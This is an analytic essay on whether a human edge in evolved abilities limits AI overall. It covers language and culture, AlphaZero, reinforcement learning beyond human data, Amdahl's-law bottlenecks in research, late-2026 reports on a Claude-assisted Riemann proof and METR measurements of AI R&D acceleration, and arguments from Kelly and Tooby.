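Sutton regards language as a thin layer over the animal mind. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, think it matters much more. They describe a vocabulary as a store of ideas that earlier generations worked out, which people acquire by learning the words. Almost every child can learn a system of number words that hardly anyone could invent. Adults who never learned number words have trouble representing exact quantities, even if they live among people who count.

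If this is right, a language model learns more than facts from text. To predict words well, it has to learn the distinctions and causal patterns that made those words useful. Much of the apparent power of an individual human brain would then come from culture, and would be available to any machine that can learn from text.

Evidence from people suggests, but doesn't prove, that language helps with some kinds of thinking. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble working out what others think and solving some spatial problems. But they also miss years of ordinary conversation and teaching, so the lack of language may not be the only cause. Adults who lose language after a stroke often do worse on some reasoning tests that use no words, though they can usually still work out what others think. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language helps people develop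 the ability to understand others' thoughts and is less necessary afterwards.

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues argue instead that language is for communicating and that thought doesn't depend on it. They found that the brain's language areas show little or no activity while people do arithmetic or think about other minds. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language can shape an ability without being involved each time someone uses that ability.

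They also propose testing this directly by training similar networks with and without language and comparing them on tasks that need no words. They predict that the networks without language would manage much of what animals do but struggle with analogies and with understanding other people's beliefs. Until someone runs that comparison on a large scale, we can't rule out that language models succeed partly because text is plentiful and easy to collect.

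### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is evidence against the view that high ability must come from a human inheritance. In 2018 Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that the program had learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games. Starting with random moves, it adjusted its network to predict which moves its search would favour and who would win. After about four hours of training, it was stronger at chess than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

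So a machine can far outperform any person at something people regard as a test of intellect, with no body, no human records and no drive except a score for winning. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero allows a cleaner comparison, because DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on the moves of expert Go players. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the one that had learned from its own games was much better at winning. Sutton takes such results as evidence that human knowledge eventually gets in the way.

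The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in 2018 that AlphaZero was hardly a blank slate. Its programmers had given it the rules, along with a method people had spent years developing for searching through possible moves. Its convolutional network was also well suited to a board. Marcus concluded that AI needs more built-in structure, including ways of representing objects, places and causes.

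He is right about what the programmers built in, but it was a small amount of code, and none of it required copying a human body or human feelings. His reply therefore supports the claim that intelligence needs innate structure but weakens the claim that engineers can't provide it. DeepMind later removed one item on his list, the built-in simulator of the rules. Its program MuZero learned to predict what it needed for its search and matched AlphaZero at all three games.

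AlphaZero's games are a better reason for caution than its built-in search. A chessboard has 64 squares, nothing on it is hidden, and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaZero also played 44 million games of chess against itself, which would take a person playing 20 games a day about 6,000 years.

### Whether human records set a ceiling

A network that perfectly predicts what people write can still surpass them in two ways, even without further training. It can know more subjects than any single author. People also make different mistakes, so their most common choice can be better than a typical individual's. If each of a hundred weak chess players finds the best move 40% of the time, and their errors are scattered over many other moves, the most common choice is still the best one.

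Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training a network on online chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000, which is beginner level. When it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a rating of about 1,500. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't outplay them, apparently because their mistakes were less varied. Averaging can remove only the mistakes that people don't all make, and it can't supply new ideas.

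Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks goes further. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The checker might run code or verify a formal proof line by line. It can accept a correct proof that no person has written, so the standard for success no longer depends on human performance.

Pretraining makes this practical. Suppose a proof takes 20 consecutive steps. A learner with a 1% chance of guessing each step would need about 10^40 attempts to find the proof, so in practice it never will. If pretraining raises the chance to 80% a step, the learner will find the proof about once in 87 attempts and can build on those successes. Karpathy's cold start problem is the lack of such successes at the beginning. Human records can help a learner get past it without limiting what it learns later.

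Researchers have disagreed about how much reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that, given many attempts at each problem, models without reinforcement learning eventually solved more problems than the versions with it. The training had mostly helped the models find, in fewer attempts, answers they could already reach. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Both groups used models that are weak by 2026 standards. The recent reports of proofs for open problems in mathematics are hard to explain as quicker retrieval of what people had written.

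The ceiling is harder to remove where results are difficult to check. Code can pass every test and still be badly designed, and training a model only on the tests does not penalize bad design. Other results arrive too late to be of much use as feedback. Patel's example was a new company, which may take ten years to succeed or fail. In the meantime, a founder relies on a sense of how things are going, which acts as a value function. A model might get a similar value function from pretraining, but then it would be relying on human opinion again.

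In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton also said that games and formal proofs suit current methods because the consequences of every move are already known. For most things, a machine would have to learn the consequences itself. Javed's example from the physical world was a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. No person has flown that way, so there are no human records to imitate, and engineers would have to understand the problem well before they could build a good simulation. A real drone could learn from its own experience, as Sutton recommends, because it would know immediately when it had hit a wall, but it could make mistakes no faster than a bat does.

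## Whether a human edge in some abilities limits AI overall

Thinking faster doesn't speed up physical processes, such as growing cells for an experiment or training a drone by letting it hit real walls. So even a machine that thinks a hundred times faster than people won't do everything a hundred times faster.

Suppose people stay ahead of machines in touch, in learning from little experience and in choosing their own goals. This would limit AI as a whole only if AI's other work depends on those abilities and machines can't get them by working with people.

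### The bottleneck calculation

A research project might take 100 days, 20 of which go on work that has to run at human or physical speed. If an AI did the other 80 days' work 100 times faster, that work would take 0.8 days and the whole project 20.8 days, making it about 4.8 times faster. Even if the AI needed no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never run more than five times faster.

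In general, if s is the share of the work that stays slow and the rest goes k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much a program will gain from extra processors. The result depends heavily on the slow share:

| Share that stays slow | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
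|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

A small amount of work that only people can do could hold back a whole project, even if AI does the rest very quickly. If that work took up 20% of the project's time before AI was used, raising the AI's speed from 100 to 1,000 times human speed barely changes the overall speedup, while cutting the human share to 5% more than triples it.

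But the calculation assumes a fixed plan, and a better planner might need fewer experiments. If the AI's choices cut the slow work from 20 days to ten, the project takes 10.8 days and runs 9.3 times as fast. With enough equipment, the AI could also run many projects at once, so its total output could grow much more than the speed of any one project. The ceiling applies only to speed, so after 20 days the AI might still have a result that no human team would have reached in 100.

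### What has to stay slow

*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) gives the best reason to expect that a large part of the work will stay slow. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years to show an effect, and nobody can speed up the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone has to check them against reality.

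This is a strong argument against expecting a very intelligent machine to cure cancer within days. But it doesn't mean people have an edge, because cells grow at the same rate for a human biologist. Evolved abilities matter only for slow work that needs human hands or judgment.

Machines can already do some of this work without hands, such as reading the output of a telescope or a DNA sequencer. Laboratory machines that move liquids between tubes don't need a person's dexterity, because every tube is in a known place. General-purpose robots are much less dependable at tasks that involve delicate contact, but an AI could hire people for those, much as Ma and Narayanan's imagined agent relied on a person to transfer money. If ten technicians could share the 20 days of slow work, it would take two days, and the whole project would run almost 36 times faster than at the start. Some work, such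 as waiting for a culture to grow, can't be divided this way.

If an AI hired technicians, people would still be more dexterous and have a better sense of touch, but this would limit the AI only as much as being unable to lay bricks limits an architect. People could also refuse to work for an AI, or require a person to approve each step. Either could slow AI down a great deal, but because of a human decision rather than an ability the AI lacks.

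Choosing a goal may take very little of a project's time. If a person spends half a day deciding what a 100-day project is for, only 0.5% of the work is limited to human speed, and AI could make the whole project up to 200 times faster. If the person also has to correct the AI every hour, the maximum speedup is far lower. Results from late 2026 include examples of both cases.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

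Mathematics needs almost no physical work, so a human edge in touch should hardly slow AI down there. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it the next day. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but readers don't have to trust him or the company to accept the result.

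IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the certificate covers the classical hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. It also reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize.

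Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that relied on some mathematics he hadn't mastered. His choice of direction evidently helped, but one success can't show whether Claude needed it. Computers checked the proof in a day, but people may take much longer to understand it. If mathematicians wait to understand each result before building on it, their reading will become the slowest part of the process.

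### Software and AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares models with people by the length of the tasks the models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

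A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, so it increased much more between 30 minutes and five hours than between three minutes and 30.

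AI research matters most to the bottleneck argument because machines that speed it up could help remove their own limits. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

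Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

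The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If AI really made part of the research 12 times as fast but the research as a whole only twice as fast, the bottleneck formula implies that about 45% of the work had not sped up at all. Unless that share shrank, the research as a whole could never run more than about 2.2 times as fast as it would without AI.

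That calculation takes at face value the employees' estimates, which came from informal polls and interviews. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, or use the time they save on less important work. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's understanding changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in this finding.

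People still direct the research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

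### Failures of judgment

METR's November update also included tasks that can't be marked automatically. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

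Office work produced a similar contrast. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task. But when the research organisation Epoch AI tried both models and four others on its own everyday work, none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

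Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do alone. Using data Google and OpenAI published on their researchers' use of AI, he found that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an increase he made to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

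Part of that gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a full factor of ten leaves a gap of three or four times. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the incomplete instructions and lack of a written definition of success in real work. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes this problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

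None of these failures involves hands or eyes. They could still reflect something people inherit, such as the emotionally shaped sense of how things are going that Sutskever thinks guides human learning. But models are also weakest where reinforcement learning is hardest to apply, because success is hard to define or takes a long time to show. If developers find a better training signal for such work and close the gap with humans without giving models bodies or drives, the inheritance explanation will have failed. If the gap persists while models keep improving at checkable tasks, that explanation will look more plausible.

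### What evolution costs people

Evolution gave people the abilities cited as their edge over AI, but also limits that machines don't share. The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's resting energy, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. In newborns it uses 65%. A larger brain would need more food, and a baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright.

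Making the brain faster also takes much more energy. Neurons send signals to each other along fibres called axons. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes signals only about 40% faster, so nearly doubling the speed takes about four times the energy. Thicker axons also take up more space, which pushes other parts of the brain further apart.

Thinner axons would save space, but they soon become unreliable. An axon fires when tiny valves in its surface open, and heat can open them by accident. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin concludes that neurons in the cortex are close to the physical limit. He thinks each improvement brings less benefit for the resources it takes, not that brains have a fixed maximum.

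Chips also have to balance speed, energy and noise, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, much less than a large AI model needs. But engineers can redesign a chip from scratch, whereas evolution has to modify parts that have existed for half a billion years. A company can also buy more electricity and construct another building, while an early human with a larger brain had to find more food and carry the extra weight.

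Human lives are also short. A scientist may study for 25 years and work for 40, and then a successor has to start again at primary school, whereas a copy of a trained network starts with what the original learned.

Inherited drives also have disadvantages. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly, points out that natural selection favoured people who did well in groups, where being likeable could work as well as being right. Some human biases may have helped our ancestors get along with their neighbours while making them worse at predicting the world. People also neglect goals they sincerely call important. Machines need not share these habits, although language models can pick some up from human text.

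### Many abilities and no ladder

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby thought human intelligence is a bundle of specialised programs for tasks such as judging distances, reading faces and avoiding infection. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015), he argued that whatever makes a program good at one subject makes it bad at others, so a mind becomes more capable by adding different programs and learning when to trust each one. He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that adding neurons or transistors alone would not produce it.

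Language models pose a problem for Tooby's view because one training method has made them good at law, chemistry and programming together. He could have replied that training produces many specialised programs inside one network, which would fit the models' uneven abilities. But his view doesn't imply that people will stay ahead of AI. He wrote that evolution had explored only a tiny part of the possible programs, and that engineers could build others with no counterpart in nature.

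Kelly also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly likewise expects machines to exceed people in many respects, but he expects no single machine to do everything better, because a mind can't be the best at everything. He also asks why human intelligence could not already be close to the maximum.

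If Kelly is right that abilities are separate, a human advantage in one can't limit AI in the others. For example, people's skill at opening jars doesn't make a machine worse at number theory. If abilities compete for the same resources, a machine that doesn't use them for touch has more left for mathematics. Kelly's argument therefore supports a lasting human edge in some abilities but undermines the inference that this edge limits AI overall.

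*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that trade-offs found in brains may come from biology rather than from intelligence itself. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed Kelly's point by citing savants, people with one extraordinary ability who have difficulty with much else. The post replies that in most people mental abilities rise and fall together, which we would not expect if improving one usually damaged another. It also suggests that a machine could switch ways of thinking on and off to suit the task, while a person whose good memory interferes with their creativity cannot switch the memory off.

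The post's title refers to mathematical theorems showing that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every conceivable problem. But most conceivable problems have no pattern to find, and nobody needs to solve them. A machine that is better than people at science, engineering and persuasion would be extremely powerful even if it were worse at remembering where acorns are buried. The post rightly concludes that machines would need to be ahead only in the abilities that matter most for changing the world. Its suggestion that machines could get a very long way before meeting trade-offs of their own is less well supported, because nobody knows where those trade-offs lie.

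Kelly also wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of machine intelligence growing exponentially. METR's time horizons now provide some evidence of this, but they measure only certain kinds of task. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two systems is better but not by how much, because a one-point gain can be trivial or enormous. Without a common unit, "ahead overall" has no exact meaning, and people have to judge by the kinds of work machines can take over.

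### Humanity as a group

In February 2026 an article in The Conversation argued that comparing AI with individual people is a mistake. Scientists depend on shared methods, on one another's criticism and on languages that took thousands of years to develop. Groups can outperform even their best members if they are diverse and communicate well. The article claims that AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate. They also learn from a narrow sample of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

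The article is right about where human achievements come from, and its standard is much harder for machines to meet. An AI that beats any individual mathematician might still fall short of all of them together over a century. But the article's claim about cooperation is out of date, because companies now run groups of AI agents that divide up work and message each other. The narrow range of languages may leave models ignorant of a great deal, but it didn't prevent a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

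*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* points out that human groups are also inefficient. Each member has to learn much the same things from scratch, and members can share knowledge only by talking, writing or demonstrating. Copies of one model start with everything the original learned, but they may all make the same mistakes and lack the diversity that makes human groups strong.

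Machines can also take part in humanity's collective work. Alpöge and Claude built their proof on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics written by many people, and members of the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof. As machines do more of this work, comparing them with humanity as a whole will become harder, because part of what humanity achieves will be their work.
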